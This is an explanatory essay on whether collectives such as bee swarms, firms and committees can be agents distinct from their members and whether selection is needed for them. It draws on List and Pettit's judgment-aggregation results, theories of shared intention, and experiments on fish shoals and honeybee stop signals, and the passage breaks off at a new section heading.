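# Group minds: whether a collective can be a distinct agent, and whether it needs selection to persist

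## What do "group mind", "agent" and "selection" mean?

A group mind is a mind that belongs to a collective (any set of interacting members, taken as a whole) rather than to one of its members. Writers on insects have called swarms of bees collective brains. Philosophers and lawyers treat companies, churches and states as agents that can hold views and keep promises. A smaller literature covers what would happen if people joined their brains together or ran many copies of one mind. The recurring questions are whether a collective can be an agent or a mind distinct from its members, and whether it needs selection, as organisms did, to arise, last and stay capable.

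A honeybee colony looking for a home raises both questions. In spring, a colony that has outgrown its hive divides. The mother queen and about half the workers fly off and settle in a cluster, usually on a nearby branch, while a newly reared daughter queen stays behind with the rest, as Seeley and Visscher (2003) describe in *Choosing a home*. Several hundred scouts then leave the cluster to search for hollow trees and other cavities, over an area that Seeley's *The astonishing behavioural versatility of nest-site scouts* puts at about 70 square kilometres. A scout that finds a suitable cavity returns and performs a waggle dance, running in a pattern on the backs of the other bees that tells them the location. Northern Woodlands' *Honeybee House Hunting* reports that Martin Lindauer, a Munich biologist, came upon this behaviour in 1949, when he saw that some bees dancing on a swarm carried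 no pollen and were covered in soot and brick dust from inspecting the city's ruins. Better sites draw longer and livelier dances, which bring more scouts. Once enough scouts have gathered at one site, the swarm gets ready to fly there, and no scout needs to have seen all the sites for this to happen.

There is a case for calling this swarm an agent. It starts without a home, collects information about a dozen or more cavities and ends up in one of them, usually a good one. When the biologists Seeley and Buhrman (2001) offered swarms one excellent nest box and four mediocre ones, the swarms picked the excellent box in four trials out of five. A sceptic can reply that there are several thousand bees on that branch, each following fairly simple rules, and that "the swarm decided" is shorthand for what they do. Colonies have ancestors and went through selection, but this doesn't show that selection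 is necessary for choosing a home in this way. That is a much stronger claim, and it is the one that would matter for firms or joined brains.

### Four meanings of "group mind"

The phrase "group mind" covers at least four different claims about a group: that its members coordinate, that it performs well at some task, that it is an agent, and that it has experiences. Evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the next.

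Coordination means only that what each member does depends on what the others do. Spectators doing a wave in a stadium coordinate without solving any problem. Coordination can even make a group worse at its job. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) lists groupthink as one of the ways collectives fail. Committee members who keep adjusting to one another's opinions lose the independent judgments that made the committee useful.

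Good group performance is usually called collective intelligence, and researchers measure it by results. The simplest example is an averaged guess. If n people estimate a quantity with independent errors of variance σ² and no shared bias, the average of their estimates has an error variance of σ²/n. The average of a hundred people's estimates therefore has a typical error one tenth the size of one person's. The hundred need not form an agent, coordinate or even meet, because a statistician can average their estimates afterwards. Since good group performance doesn't require coordination, the four claims are not a series in which each depends on the one before. Pilgrim and colleagues also point to group performance that results from selfish behaviour, as when animals that hide behind one another form a herd, or when traders who care only for their own profit help to set prices that allocate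 resources efficiently. A market can do this without having any beliefs about the goods being traded.

A group agent, by contrast, has representations and goals of its own and acts on them. Philip Pettit uses "mind" in this sense in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003). He argues that groups that avow purposes have to hold themselves to reason as groups, and that such groups are intentional subjects. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, also treats group agents as non-human, goal-directed agents, and asks separately whether they could bear responsibility or have rights.

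Some biological definitions of an agent require less. In *How an Agential Account of Biological Individuality Can Come Apart from Concepts of the Organism*, Mann (2024) defines a goal as just a means by which an entity orients itself towards some state of affairs, and the entity need not be aware of the goal. She treats the beehive as the agent because the workers' activities serve its survival and reproduction ahead of their own.

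None of this requires the group to feel anything. A firm can have a policy on overdue invoices, find that its debtors are ignoring it and tighten the policy, and this doesn't imply that the firm feels annoyed. Some group agents may have experiences, but showing that would take a further argument and probably a theory of what consciousness requires. In the bees' case, coordination is clear and there is good evidence of performance. Whether the swarm counts as an agent depends a good deal on the definition, and the nest-box trials provide no evidence about whether it has experiences.

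### Selection

The standard conditions for evolution by natural selection come from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970). Individuals in a population differ (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population will change.

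Lewontin later reworded the condition on heredity, with good reason. As Godfrey-Smith (2007) explains in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, offspring need only resemble their parents in the trait, not in fitness. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects how many offspring its members have.

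Counting offspring is not quite the right way to measure fitness either. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types that both reproduce by splitting in two, one after a day and the other after two days. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring. The daily growth factor λ of each type, however, is the solution of

1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x),

where the sum runs over ages x, l(x) is the chance of reaching age x and m(x) is the number of offspring at that age. This gives λ = 2 for the quick type and λ = √2, about 1.41, for the slow one. Starting from equal numbers, the quick type outnumbers the slow one by 32 to 1 after ten days. So time matters as well as number, which is worth remembering with collectives, many of which reproduce slowly or never.

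Genes and bodies are not part of the three principles, so Lewontin concluded that anything with variation, reproduction and heredity may evolve, including whole populations and species, and that the inheritance may be cultural. He also complained that biologists had plenty of theory about units other than the individual but almost no direct evidence. The principles establish that groups can undergo selection, but observation is needed to find out whether a given kind of group does.

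Honeybee colonies fit the scheme well. They differ from one another, they produce new colonies by swarming, and queens pass on their genes. A colony that settles in a cramped or exposed cavity is presumably less likely to last, but Seeley and Buhrman had no figures in 2001 on how colonies fared in different boxes. They judged the boxes by which ones the bees preferred, and acknowledged that they were assuming the preference to be adaptive.

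For selection to act on the colony, the colony has to succeed or fail as a unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains the technical term for such a unit, "interactor", which means an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators, such as genes, to be copied more than others. If a disease kills the weaker bees in every hive alike, no hive gains on another, and the differences that matter are between bees. If hives die because they moved into bad cavities, the differences that matter are between hives. Often both happen at once, and biologists then use an algebraic formula called the Price equation to separate the two effects.

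The word "selection" also covers processes that differ greatly in power. A single round of selection removes some variants. Selection by survival continues as long as things differ in how long they last, even though none of them reproduces. Cumulative selection acts repeatedly on the variants that earlier rounds retained, so small improvements build up into complex adaptations. Godfrey-Smith discusses a case he calls culling, in which a disease kills individuals of one type faster than another and nobody reproduces. The mix of types changes, which might already count as evolution by a common textbook criterion. But he thinks it is largely right to regard culling as one part of evolution by natural selection that isn't sufficient on its own.

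Cumulative selection can need far fewer tries than a single winnowing. Suppose an ability needs twenty separate improvements, each of which turns up in one try out of ten. A single winnowing that must find all twenty together has to search about 10²⁰ candidates. If each improvement is useful by itself and descendants keep it, a lineage needs about ten tries per step, or two hundred in all. This example favors cumulative selection, because in real cases a step may be useless until others are in place. Still, a recession that bankrupts the weakest tenth of firms is a winnowing, and it can only leave the best of what was already there. Anyone who claims that group minds need selection ought to say which of these processes they mean.

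Anyone who claims that a collective needs selection should also say whether they mean a particular collective or its kind. Seeley and Buhrman made swarms by shaking a kilogram of workers, about 7,500 bees, out of a hive and later setting them down beside their caged queen. Within an hour the bees had clustered around her and were behaving like a natural swarm. No selection among swarms took place in that hour. The bees had inherited dispositions from earlier generations of colonies, and a collective whose members arrive ready to cooperate can form very quickly.

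### Persistence

A collective can persist by continuing to exist, by keeping the same organisation and goals, or by keeping its abilities, and these do not always go together. A company that begins by milling timber and later makes telephones still exists, at least in law, but its goals and most of its organisation have changed. An army that has not fought for forty years may keep its regiments, ranks and purpose but lose much of its skill. When a swarm leaves a hive, the hive loses its queen and half its workers but carries on under a daughter queen, so an organisation can survive a large turnover of members.

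Selection may matter more for preserving abilities that depend on copying than for continued existence, since some things last simply because nothing destroys them. An individual's memory ends with its life, as Pilgrim and colleagues note, whereas a collective can store information indefinitely if its members keep sharing and copying it. But each copy can introduce errors. In a weakly selected collective, where selection is too weak to remove these errors, chance and miscopying largely determine which traits remain. The collective need not decay, however, since teaching or written records might correct the errors instead.

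### Bees, firms, aspens and crowds

| Collective | How agent-like it is as a whole | How strongly selection acts on it as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee colony | Fairly: it gathers information and acts on it as a unit, at least when choosing a home | Strongly: colonies vary, reproduce and pass on traits |
| Firm | Very: it has stated goals, records and procedures for deciding | Probably weakly: firms fail at different rates but seldom have offspring that resemble them |
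| Clonal aspen grove (many trunks on one root system) | Hardly, on most definitions | Appreciably, but mainly through selection by survival |
| Crowd in a street | Hardly | Hardly: it disperses and leaves no successors |

These placings are rough, and the aspen grove's depends on how demanding the definition of agency is. Mann lets growth count toward minimal agency, so on her view the grove might rank higher in agency than it does here. Still, there is no contradiction in describing the firm as having a good deal of agency but little selection, or the grove as having little agency but a fair amount of selection. Whether a collective is an agent is therefore logically separate from whether selection has acted on it.

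Mann draws a similar distinction within biology, between agents, evolutionary individuals and organisms. She holds that a beehive is an agent and an evolutionary individual but not an organism, because each bee has its own metabolism. Her concept of an agent may depend on selection more than it appears to, because the goals that define it are survival and possibly reproduction, which we would expect selection to favour. A charity set up to wipe out one disease and then close down would fit the definition badly, though it seems to be an agent.

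Agency and selection are logically separate, but this does not show that agency can arise with no selection anywhere in its history. The people who run a firm, for example, are products of cumulative selection, and they may have copied its procedures from other firms that survived.

People also have a good reason to link the two questions. When the parts of something serve the whole, some of them to their own great detriment, selection on the whole is the standard explanation. Mann reports that in honeypot ant colonies, up to half the workers store food in their own abdomens and spend their lives hanging from the roof of the nest. It is hard to see what such an ant gains for itself, but the arrangement makes sense if colonies with these workers did better than colonies without them. Selection on the whole is the explanation that needs no designer, but it is not the only possible one. A firm's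 accountants, for example, serve the firm because it pays them and somebody designed the job.

Watson and Levin (2023), in *The collective intelligence of evolution and development*, dispute the usual contrast between organisms and collectives. On the usual view, an organism's parts work together because selection or reward acted on the whole organism, while most collectives are not units of selection and so cannot be explained this way. But every organism is itself a collective, made of parts whose ancestors once lived on their own. Models of neural networks also identify conditions under which a network can become intelligent through local learning alone, with no feedback to the system as a whole. Watson and Levin conjecture that the relationships that turn a collective into a unit of selection are the same ones that turn it into an integrated self. If they are right, agency and selection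 would tend to occur together in nature, even though neither implies the other by definition, and the firm would be hard to fit into this pattern.

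## When is a group an agent distinct from its members?

Among the collectives compared so far, the firm has the strongest claim to be an agent. The philosophers List and Pettit give the fullest argument for taking such claims literally. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), they proved a formal result about groups that judge connected questions, and in their book *Group Agency* (2011) they built a theory on it. They use "agent" as above, to mean something that acts on its own representations and goals. A firm that believes a competitor is about to cut prices, wants to keep its customers and therefore cuts its own prices would qualify, if "believes" and "wants" are the right words for what goes on in a firm.

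List and Pettit settle whether groups are agents with a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, explains it through Dennett's example of a computer that plays chess. Predicting the computer's next move from its circuits, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance, is close to hopeless in practice. It is much easier to assume that the computer knows the rules and wants to win, and then work out what such a player would do, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. By his test, something is an agent if treating it as one explains and predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. The test doesn't depend on what the thing is made of, so a group of people can pass it. It also doesn't require experiences, which List thinks group agents lack.

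The intentional stance only works on systems whose attitudes are coherent. If a system believes p and learns that q follows from p, it has to believe q or give up one of those two beliefs. If it wants something and believes that a certain act would bring it about, it has to tend to perform that act, other things being equal. Pettit calls this rational unity. List and Pettit add that an agent's beliefs should mostly be true.

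Pettit finds a deflating reply to all this in the work of the philosopher Anthony Quinton. Quinton wrote that to say the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws is to say that all or most industrial workers are. If every group attitude is shorthand of this kind, counting the group as another agent alongside its members counts the same people twice. Quinton seems to be right about a committee that takes unrelated questions one at a time by majority vote, because its view on each question is simply what most members think, but his account runs into trouble when the questions are connected.

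### The discursive dilemma

Suppose three trustees run a village hall. They have to judge whether the roof will fail within five years (p), whether they should start raising money now if it will (if p, then q), and whether they should start raising money now (q). As in standard propositional logic, the conditional is false only if p is true and q is false.

| | p | If p, then q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
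| Asha | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Cora | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's views are consistent. Ben expects the roof to fail but thinks fundraising can wait. Cora would raise money for a failing roof but thinks this one is sound. Yet by majority, the group accepts that the roof will fail and that a failing roof would require raising money now, but rejects raising money now. A person who held all three views would be inconsistent.

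Legal scholars came across the problem in courts with several judges. If a defendant is liable only when a valid contract existed and the defendant broke it, a majority of judges can find that there was a contract, another majority can find a breach, and a third majority can find that the defendant isn't liable. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can let its members' views on each question determine its own, or it can keep its views consistent, but it cannot be certain of doing both.

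Pettit argues that this can happen even to groups that avoid voting on their reasons, as most do, because their past decisions become premises. He imagines a political party that votes in March against raising taxes and in June for more defence spending, and in September has to vote on spending in other areas. One member opposes tax rises and would pay for more defence by cutting elsewhere. Another also opposes tax rises, but would cut defence and spend more elsewhere. The third wants higher taxes and more spending on everything. Each member's budget adds up, but the majorities favour no tax rise, more for defence and more for the rest, which doesn't add up unless the party borrows. Pettit thinks such a party would become a laughing stock and so has to impose consistency on itself. Real parties seem to survive more inconsistency than he suggests, though he allows that a group may sometimes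 live with it.

### The impossibility theorem

Replacing majority voting with another rule does not help much. List and Pettit consider any rule that takes the members' judgments on a set of propositions, called the agenda, and returns judgments for the group. The agenda must contain at least two independent propositions, their conjunction, and its negation. The trustees' agenda qualifies because accepting "if p, then q" amounts to denying the conjunction of p and not-q. List and Pettit ask whether a rule can meet the following conditions.

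Universal domain requires the rule to work for every combination of judgments members might hold, provided each member's own judgments are rational. Anonymity requires that it not matter who holds which judgments, so if Ben and Cora swapped views, the group's view would stay the same. Systematicity requires the group's judgment on a proposition to depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition, so if two votes are enough for p, they must be enough for q.

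The output must also be rational, meaning complete, consistent and deductively closed. For every proposition on the agenda, the group has to accept either the proposition or its negation, but not both. It also has to accept anything on the agenda that follows from what it accepts.

No rule meets all these conditions. List and Pettit prove this for groups of any size, but the trustees' table is sufficient to prove it for three members. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of yes votes matters, and that the same numbers count as enough for every proposition. Two trustees accept p, and one accepts not-p. Since the group must accept exactly one of these, either two votes are enough and one is not, or one vote is enough and two are not. The group contradicts itself in both cases. If two votes are enough and one is not, it accepts p and "if p, then q" but rejects q. If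 one vote is enough and two are not, a strange rule that the conditions still permit, it accepts q on Asha's vote alone but rejects "if p, then q", which q implies.

How much this matters depends on how reasonable the conditions are. List and Pettit call universal domain scarcely contestable and anonymity compelling, but they concede that systematicity is demanding. Dietrich and List (2009) report in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* that theorists have since worked out which agendas allow a rule to satisfy closely related requirements.

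### Ways out, and what the group then believes

Many groups reach coherent positions, so they must be giving something up. They could give up completeness by requiring more than a simple majority. Moen (2021) explains in *Eliminating Group Agency* that with k connected propositions, a threshold above (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. The three trustees would need more than two thirds, which means unanimity, so they would end up with no view on any of the propositions.

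They could also hope that discussion will align their opinions. Suppose an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it stand to one side of all those who reject it. The majority will then always agree with the person in the middle, whose views are coherent. Asha, Ben and Cora can't be lined up this way, and discussion might not change that. The trustees could instead let the chair decide everything, but then the hall's opinions would be the chair's, and the board would lose the benefit of what the other two know.

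List and Pettit prefer to relax systematicity and treat some propositions differently from others. In premise-based voting, the trustees vote on p and on "if p, then q" and deduce the rest. They accept both premises, so the board holds that it should start raising money now, though two of its three members think it should not. In a conclusion-based procedure, they would vote on q alone and reject it. They would then have to reject p or the conditional as well, and the vote on q doesn't indicate which. Another rule selects the consistent set of judgments that involves the fewest disagreements with the members' votes. Moen reports that this rule yields q in a case like this one, but by a simple count Asha's, Ben's and Cora's own sets tie at four disagreements each.

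Pettit now favours a less mechanical procedure, a straw vote with feedback. The members vote, check whether the result is consistent, and if it isn't, discuss what to change before voting again. Cora might vote for the fundraising because the board is on record as expecting the roof to fail, even though she doubts the premise. Or Ben might persuade the others to give up the conditional. If Cora gives way, the board again holds a view that two of its three members privately reject, but this time they reached it by asking what it made sense for the board to think.

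A group can even hold a view that every member rejects. List and Pettit describe workers who own their company and must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to forgo it if the danger is serious, the measure effective and the loss of pay bearable. Each of the three workers rejects a different premise and accepts the other two, so each opposes the sacrifice. But every premise has a two-to-one majority, so under premise-based voting the company gives up the pay rise. Division of labour can produce the same effect. In a case that Moen takes from Dietrich and List, a group lets one set of experts decide p and another decide "if p, then q". Each set accepts the proposition it decides and rejects the other. Everyone rejects q, but the group is committed to it. Something similar presumably happens in large organisations, where few people see all the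 premises.

### What kind of distinctness is this?

In a sense, the group's view still depends entirely on its members. Copying all their judgments, together with their readiness to accept a certain procedure, would also copy the group's judgments. Philosophers call this supervenience, and Pettit insists on it to make clear that he is not positing a spirit separate from the committee's members. List holds in *Group agency and social ontology* that social science often needs to ascribe beliefs and goals to groups, but that group agency has individualistic foundations.

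However, the group's view on q depends on the members' attitudes as a whole and on the voting procedure, not just on the members' views on q. If one trustee in a neighbouring hall voted like Asha and the other two voted like Ben, the votes on q would be the same in both halls, one for and two against. But the neighbours would reject "if p, then q" by two to one, so under premise-based voting they would reject q, while the first hall accepts it. The procedure matters too, because the first hall would also reject q if it used a conclusion-based procedure.

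Pettit calls such a group distinct from its members in the sense that it can form attitudes that differ sharply from theirs, even though it could not exist without them. These attitudes include intentions. When the chair of the workers' meeting announces that the company will forgo the pay rise, no worker yet intends to help bring that about. The group's intention then causes the workers to form their own.

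This is enough to refute Quinton's account of group belief, but it doesn't by itself show that the group is an agent. A spreadsheet that collected three people's votes and applied the premise-based rule would also produce an answer that most of them rejected, and few people would call it an agent. For Pettit, agency depends on what the group does with the answer. The trustees have to treat q as settled, start raising money, and either stand by q or openly revise it when it bears on a later question.

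A political party deserves reproach for inconsistency if its manifesto promises lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else. If polls find that the public wants all of these, it makes no sense to reproach the public, because each person polled may have consistent views. Pettit concludes that groups such as parties are not only agents but persons, although of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety".

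### Shared intentions, commitments and projects

Most of what people do together doesn't seem to involve a distinct group agent. Suppose two neighbours carry a wardrobe downstairs. According to the philosopher Michael Bratman, they share an intention if each intends that they carry it, each intends this because both do, and all of this is common knowledge between them. Each of these intentions belongs to one neighbour or the other, and Bratman says that shared intention does not require a "superagent".

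Pettit accepts Bratman's account for cases like the wardrobe, but objects that a group could meet Bratman's conditions and still be incoherent. The party with the impossible budget would meet them if its members all knew and accepted that the group's view is whatever most of them vote for on the day. Pettit agrees that a group needs some such mutual awareness before it can be said to have a purpose, but adds that it also needs a way to keep its judgments consistent over time. So the two accounts may fit different cases, with Bratman's covering far more of ordinary life. They conflict only if someone claims that Bratman's conditions fully explain what a firm or a court is.

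The philosopher Margaret Gilbert starts from obligation. If two people are out for a walk together and one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment, which the two make together and neither can cancel alone. On her view, a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believing it as a body, whatever each of them thinks in private. Gilbert therefore accepts that there are plural subjects, and disagrees with List and Pettit mainly about what makes them. Unlike a voting rule, her account explains why Ben, who voted against q, does something wrong if he tells a newspaper that the hall has no plans to raise money. Pettit's reply to Bratman also applies to Gilbert, since people can jointly commit to an inconsistent set of propositions. But Pettit agrees with her that statements about what "we" think can't be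 reduced to statements about what each "I" thinks.

Gilbert's starting point also bears on a puzzle that Townsend (2013) raises for Pettit in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*. On Pettit's account, a set of people becomes an agent by undertaking to reason as a group. But undertaking something looks like the act of an agent, so it is unclear who does it. The reply most open to Pettit is that nobody has to decide this as a group. He points out that members cannot vote on every procedure they follow, because that would lead to an infinite regress, so they must follow some just because that is how things are done and nobody objects. If so, a group could become an agent by habit, without any founding act.

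On Carol Rovane's view, a commitment to reason and act from a single point of view for the sake of some project makes an agent, and human beings who share such a project can deliberate as one. Voting comes too late to achieve this, because each voter has already finished reasoning alone. A research team that argues its way to a design, with everyone weighing everyone's reasons, would be a better example of a group agent than a court that counts votes. The straw vote with feedback comes somewhat closer to Rovane's view, because the members ask what the group should think rather than what each of them thinks.

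Pettit agrees with Rovane that integrated groups can be persons, but he disagrees that the individual and the group compete on roughly equal terms for control of what a member does. He gives the individual priority because people choose whether to join and leave groups, and because others praise the member, rather than the group, for doing their part. He adds that two people with opposed personal reasons may run out of arguments and have to toss a coin or fight, and he cannot see how a person and a committee could do that within one person's mind.

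### Are the members the only thinkers?

A more direct attack starts with grammar. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, asks what makes a sentence like "we lifted the piano" true. It can mean that each of us did so separately, on different occasions:

(each x of us)(there is an event e)(x is an agent of e, and e is a lifting of the piano).

Or it can mean that we did it together:

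(there is an event e)(each x of us)(x is an agent of e, and e is a lifting of the piano).

The formulas differ only in the order of the first two phrases. In the collective reading, one event has several agents, all of them people. "We solved the crossword" works the same way. A group may well have solved a problem that none of its members could have solved, but it doesn't follow that the group did any thinking. Ludwig imagines a problem that takes three lifetimes to solve, with each person taking over the work when the previous one dies. They solve it together, but only one person is thinking at any time.

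Ludwig criticizes work by Theiner, Allen and Goldstone on groups that perform tasks well, and such performance needs its own assessment. He sets List and Pettit's argument aside and grants that a group could in principle have a mind. But his analysis extends naturally to their argument. "The board adopted q" would mean that there was one event of adopting q and that each trustee was an agent of it, which doesn't require that anyone, including the board, believe q.

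The realist (someone who holds that group agents really exist) can reply that for years after adopting q, the board acts as though q were true, draws conclusions from it and corrects members who forget it, and that this is what believing q amounts to for anything that passes Dennett's test. This would not satisfy Ludwig, who wants to know whether the group has original intentionality, meaning states that are about something in their own right. The words on a shopping list are about milk only because somebody uses them that way. Some philosophers hold that a state has a definite content only thanks to natural selection or individual training, which would make selection a condition of having a mind at all. Pettit, who defends realism, answers that a group needs neither, because its judgments get their content from the words its members use to express them. That frees group agents from needing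 a history of selection, but it also makes the content of their beliefs look borrowed, like the shopping list's.

### Strategic votes

Moen accepts Dennett's test for the sake of argument and claims that groups don't pass it reliably, because their parts are agents with plans of their own. For example, a committee might grant a junior academic tenure if and only if she is both a good researcher and a good teacher. One member thinks she is both, another thinks she is only a good researcher, and the third thinks she is only a good teacher. If the committee uses premise-based voting, deciding on research and teaching separately, and everyone votes sincerely, she gets tenure against the wishes of two of the three members. But those two can foresee this. If they care about the outcome, the second member votes against her research and the third votes against her teaching, so she fails on both counts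 and is denied tenure, as she would be if the committee voted directly on tenure.

Moen argues that members who care most about getting the reasons right will vote strategically in the opposite direction. Under a conclusion-based procedure, both doubters vote for tenure so that the record will show the strength each of them sees in the candidate, though few committee members would actually do this. She then gets tenure under either procedure. The outcome therefore depends on which propositions the members care about, and the rule that was supposed to give the group a mind of its own makes no difference. Moen concludes that we understand the committee better by looking at its members.

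Strategic votes can also make a group believe something that none of its members believes. In Moen's example, a party will back cuts in greenhouse gas emissions if it accepts three premises: that emissions cause global warming, that cuts won't harm the economy and that they won't intolerably restrict liberty. All three members accept the first. One rejects the claim about the economy and another the claim about liberty, so both oppose the policy, but each premise has a majority. To be safe, the two opponents vote against all three premises. The party now officially denies that emissions cause warming, though all its members know that they do. This makes no sense from the intentional stance, because the evidence was plain and a rational believer would have followed it. Moen compares such a group to a broken machine, whose parts one has to examine to see what went wrong. The example does require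 the opponents to be unsure how others will vote. If they knew, either of them could defeat the policy by joining the other against a single premise, and the party could still accept that emissions cause warming.

List and Pettit suggest two remedies for strategic voting. One is to choose a procedure that suits what the members care about, so that lying gains them nothing. The other is to encourage members to care about honesty by making honest voters esteemed and manipulators disliked. Moen replies that the first remedy leaves members' preferences in control and that the second needs people to know one another's sincere opinions and to disapprove of a trick that most of them wanted to work. List and Pettit admit they find it hard to see how to bring about the right preferences. Dietrich and List also give formal grounds for the worry about strategic voting by proving that, on connected agendas,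 dictatorships are the only reasonable rules that nobody could ever manipulate.

Still, a rule can be open to manipulation without people manipulating it often, and Moen argues from incentives and has no figures on how committees vote. In the tenure case, the voters lie because the committee uses premise-based voting, so the procedure helps explain the result even if it doesn't determine it. The party's platform may also remain the best guide to how the party will vote on a carbon tax, however its members arrived at that platform. Moen can accept much of this, since he claims only that treating a group as an agent helps less reliably than treating a person as one. People may deceive themselves, but they don't contain smaller agents who cast false votes.

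### Is usefulness enough?

Moen and Ludwig resist the idea of group agents for different reasons. The disagreement with Moen is partly about how often a group's behaviour fits the beliefs and goals ascribed to it, so more evidence could narrow it. Such evidence wouldn't narrow the disagreement with Ludwig, because on his view a group could behave exactly as if it had beliefs and still have none.

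Pettit thinks that if a group does everything a believer does, the sceptic can say very little about what is missing. The sceptic can't point to a lack of special mental material, because neurons aren't made of any either, or to control by an outsider, because the group forms its judgments through its own procedures. This is a fair challenge, but Dennett's test is permissive. Moen notes that chess computers and plants that blossom in spring also pass it. If passing it is enough to be an agent, the claim that a firm is one is less remarkable than it first sounds.

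In later work, Pettit sets a stricter standard. In *How to tell if a group is an agent*, he argues that in practice only a group's dealings with others can establish that it is an agent, and that the group agents we recognise can all make contracts and commitments. Pettit (2023) lists five elements of group agency, including flexibility in pursuing purposes, the acquiescence of members, and a voice that the members authorise to speak for the group. This standard seems to exclude a swarm of bees, which may pass Dennett's test when it picks a nest site but cannot make contracts or commitments.

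A supplier who has dealt with a firm for ten years can often predict when it will pay, even if all the clerks have changed and the supplier doesn't know who runs the accounts department. Each payment can also be explained by what individuals did, but that explanation would change from year to year, and a supplier who relied on it would miss the pattern that makes the firm predictable. If a group is an agent whenever treating it as one is useful in this way, some firms are agents distinct from their members. They are agents to a degree, because the usefulness varies. The same board might qualify in a quiet year and stop qualifying when its members split into factions and vote against one another's premises.

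## What observations show that a group, and not its members, is solving a problem?

To credit a group with solving a problem, experimenters need evidence that it does something no member does, and that the pattern of interaction among members explains this better than any member's ability. Those who work with fish, insects or small groups of people can look for this evidence by watching each member, testing members alone and comparing the results with what the group does. A supplier, by contrast, may find it useful to treat a firm as an agent while knowing little about what goes on inside it.

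Both parts of the test are necessary. A crowd can disperse and a single person can't, but only because of what "disperse" means. Wilson, in *Collective Intentionality in Non-Human Animals*, gives dispersal as an example of something a group does through its members' separate actions. Interaction alone isn't enough either. An ant that senses danger releases an alarm pheromone, a chemical that makes her neighbours react, and soon much of the colony is alert. The review *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* describes the gap between individual and colony in this case as practically nonexistent, since one ant noticed the danger and the rest followed her lead. The averaged guesses of people who never meet also fail the test, because there is no interaction to explain their accuracy.

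### Fish that find the shade

Golden shiners are small fish that live in shoals and prefer dark water. Berdahl, Torney and colleagues (2013) exposed them to shifting patterns of light, alone and in groups. Theiner reports in *Collaboration, Exploitation, and Distributed Animal Cognition* that single fish did only slightly better than chance at staying in the shade, while shoals did better the larger they were. A shiner responds to the brightness at its own position, but it can't tell in which direction the water gets darker. It just swims more slowly in the dark and stays close to its neighbours.

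Those two habits are enough to steer the shoal towards the dark. When one edge of the shoal enters a darker patch, the fish there slow down, and the others turn towards them. Once inside, they all slow down and bunch up in the darkest part. The change in brightness across the water becomes a difference in speed across the shoal. No fish measures that difference, so no individual fish's ability explains why the shoal turns the right way.

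This result passes the test about as clearly as any result could. Still, a sledge with one runner on gravel turns towards the gravel for much the same reason, and nobody thinks the sledge has solved a problem. The shoal's turn looks like a solution because it meets a need for shade, but that need seems to belong to each fish.

### Bees that interrupt one another

House-hunting honeybees are a less clear case because, as Theiner points out, a scout can judge a cavity by herself, so her competence is of the same kind as the swarm's. Some of the swarm's accuracy may come from pooling judgments. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 voters are each independently right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But no scout can make the swarm settle on one site. If two sites are equally good, the dances for both could go on recruiting indefinitely, and a swarm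 that takes off with its scouts divided may have trouble staying together.

*Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (Seeley et al., 2011) partly answers this question by describing a signal that scouts sometimes give to dancing bees. A scout butts her head against the dancer and vibrates for about a fifth of a second. The team filmed 40 dancers on two swarms, and 23 of them received a total of 109 stop signals. These dancers didn't stop at once, but on average they gave up about 36 seconds after the signals began. On three more swarms, the signals came mostly near the ends of dances, even long ones. This suggests that the signals caused the dancing to stop. If they had merely become more likely as a dance went on, long dances should have attracted plenty of them midway.

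The researchers then took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural cavities and offered each a pair of identical nest boxes. They marked the scouts at one box with pink paint and those at the other with yellow. While a swarm was still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts that had visited the other box and only 24 from scouts that had visited their own. After the choice, the figures were 185 and 210, roughly in proportion to the number of scouts of each colour. In two further swarms offered only one box, 26 per cent of dancers received stop signals during the choice, against 66 per cent in the swarms offered two. So the scouts seem to use the signals first to suppress support for the rival site and then, as the swarm prepares to leave, to stop all dancing.

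Seeley and his colleagues compare this with the Usher–McClelland model of decisions in primate brains, in which populations of neurons accumulate evidence for different options and inhibit one another. Leaving out the noise, a simple version for two options is

dy₁/dt = I₁ − ky₁ − wy₂

dy₂/dt = I₂ − ky₂ − wy₁

where y₁ and y₂ are the activity of the two populations, I₁ and I₂ the evidence reaching them, k the rate at which activity leaks away and w the strength with which each population inhibits the other. If the options are equally good, then I₁ = I₂, and the lead D = y₁ − y₂ changes at the rate

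dD/dt = (w − k)D.

When inhibition is weaker than the leak, any lead shrinks and the two populations stay level, but when it is stronger, a small accidental lead grows until one side wins.

The team's own model of the swarm is more complicated because they derived it from the bees' rules of behaviour, but it has a similar threshold. When two sites are equally good, the swarm stays in a stable deadlock unless there are enough stop signals, in which case it picks a site at random. Deadlock also persists if scouts signal to every dancer they meet instead of mainly to supporters of the other site. This fits the second half of the test well, because the same bees giving the same signals succeed or fail depending on whom they signal to. But that result comes from the model, and the researchers didn't block the signals in a live swarm to see whether it got stuck.

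The likeness to a brain is suggestive, but a sceptic might say that shared equations alone are weak evidence that a group is making a decision. Two species that compete for the same food can follow very similar equations, with one driving out the other when competition between them is strong enough. Nobody concludes from this that the two species have made a decision together.

### Ants that know too little to be misled

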